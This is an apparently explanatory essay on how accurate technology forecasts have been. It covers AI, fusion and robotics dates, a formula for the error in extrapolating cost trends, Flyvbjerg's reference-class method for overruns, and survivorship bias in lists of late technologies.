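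| AI researchers, 2016: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not by December 2026 |
| Ford, 2016: a taxi without a steering wheel | 2021 | Never launched |
| ITER's partners, 2006: first plasma | 2016 | Research now due to start in 2034 |

The 2016 survey of AI researchers is especially useful because the same people forecast one task too early and another too late. They thought AI was about six years from folding laundry and 34 years from succeeding at the Putnam math competition. They had the order wrong, as Moravec's paradox gave them reason to suspect.

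Except for solar panels, the forecasts in the table that were too late concern work done on a computer, and those that were too early concern machines that must move, carry people or hold a plasma. The economist John Kay saw a similar pattern in Kahn and Wiener's list. Someone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. In Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, mobile phones and computers are the main exceptions to the general rule that forecasts are too optimistic.

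Forecasts about computing may score well partly because of how they were graded. Albright found that about 80% of computer and communications forecasts were correct, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti reported scores of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Both studies gave full credit for anything that existed by the final year. If a field moves faster than people expect, almost everything they predict "by 2020" will exist by then, even if they misjudged the timing. Fusion and household robots belong mostly with the physical technologies, so there is more reason to doubt their dates than dates for software.

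### Extending a measured trend

If a technology already has a price, a forecaster can extend the price trend and calculate how wrong it is likely to be. Costs tend to fall by a percentage each year, so the calculation uses the logarithm of the cost. Let K be the typical scatter of the yearly changes around their average, m the number of past years measured and t the number of years ahead. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then roughly:

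s = K × √(t + t²/m)

The t term under the square root comes from good and bad years still to come. The t²/m term comes from estimating the trend from a limited period of data, and it is the larger term in long forecasts.

Suppose a battery costs $100 and would make a household robot affordable at $50. Over the past 20 years its cost has fallen by about 10% a year, with a scatter of 15%. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 100 × e^(−1), or $37. The error is:

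s = 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20) ≈ 0.58

The 95% range runs from $12 to $115, so the battery could even become more expensive. The same formula gives the chance that it will cost less than $50 in any given year:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Chance of costing under $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | 30% |
| 10 | $37 | 70% |
| 20 | $14 | 92% |

A founder who extended the line would announce that the battery will reach $50 in seven years. The table adds the uncertainty around that forecast, and an investor can use it to decide how many years of funding the company needs. Tests on the past costs of about 50 technologies suggest that ranges like these are roughly the right size, provided the forecaster allows for runs of good or bad years.

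The method has done well in AI, where forecasters can extrapolate a measure of capability instead of cost. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the best model could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour, with a 50% success rate. The length of task that models could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. Simply extending that trend for three more doublings gives eight-hour tasks by December 2026, and AI agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more.

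But a trend can stop, and a physicist who extended the trend in fusion's triple product in the late 1990s would have missed the stagnation that followed. The formula allows for ordinary scatter, but not for a field that can no longer afford to build its next machine. It is also useless for products that nobody has sold, such as fusion electricity or molecular factories, because they have no price history. A trend in the price of magnets or microscopes covers only one part of the cost.

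### Adjusting a plan by comparable projects

A company building its first plant can base its forecast on what happened to similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, developed this method from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They had noticed that planners work out each step of their own project and ignore how often such plans go wrong. With Flyvbjerg's method, planners choose a reference class of finished projects, find how far each one overran, and increase the new estimate accordingly.

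In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg helped prepare figures on cost overruns for Britain's Department for Transport. Half of the rail projects in his sample cost at least 40% more than planned, and a fifth overran by more than 57%. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of exceeding the budget should therefore add 57% to it. The same method works for completion dates.

The planner doesn't have to identify what will go wrong, which is a great advantage because the causes of delay are often unforeseen. The difficulty is choosing the reference class. In Flyvbjerg's later figures, the average cost overrun is 120% for nuclear power stations and 1% for solar farms. A fusion plant budgeted at $4 billion would cost $8.8 billion with the nuclear overrun and $4.04 billion with the solar one. Fusion companies often say they will build identical modules in factories, as solar manufacturers do. Until one of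 them has built several plants, the nuclear figure is the safer choice.

Even a forecast based on Flyvbjerg's reference classes could be too optimistic, because those classes consist of finished projects that used technology that basically worked. A fusion plant also carries the risk that the plasma will not behave as expected, which no overrun figure includes. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting Commonwealth Fusion Systems' construction schedule than to forecasting whether Helion's physics will work.

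### What a list of late technologies leaves out

A list of unrealised technologies makes forecasters' dates look worse than they were because it leaves out the successes. Suppose experts predict that 100 technologies will take an average of 20 years to arrive, and their dates are unbiased, so half arrive early. Forty years after the forecasts, perhaps 15 still haven't arrived. A writer who lists only those 15 will find that every forecast was too optimistic, and may conclude that experts are always too optimistic.

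People also remember bold dates better than cautious ones. Writers still quote Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast for AI, but few mention Michie's much more cautious 1973 poll. People who think a technology is impossible or centuries away seldom publish a date, so even the forecasts collected by Takeda and colleagues for fusion and by Armstrong and Sotala for AI overrepresent people who had a date to offer.

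The recent AI cases have the opposite problem. Steinhardt's result became well known because it was surprising, and an accurate forecast would have attracted less attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is better evidence because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and scored the hydrogen forecasts as well as the Olympiad ones.

Kahn and Wiener's list is valuable for the same reason. They wrote down 100 expectations in one year, and Albright scored them all, so neither the failures nor the successes could be left out. Such a list still omits everything the forecasters failed to imagine. Kott and Perconti did not count the military technologies that had appeared by 2020 but that no one on their list had forecast, and they considered this a more serious weakness than any disagreement among their judges.
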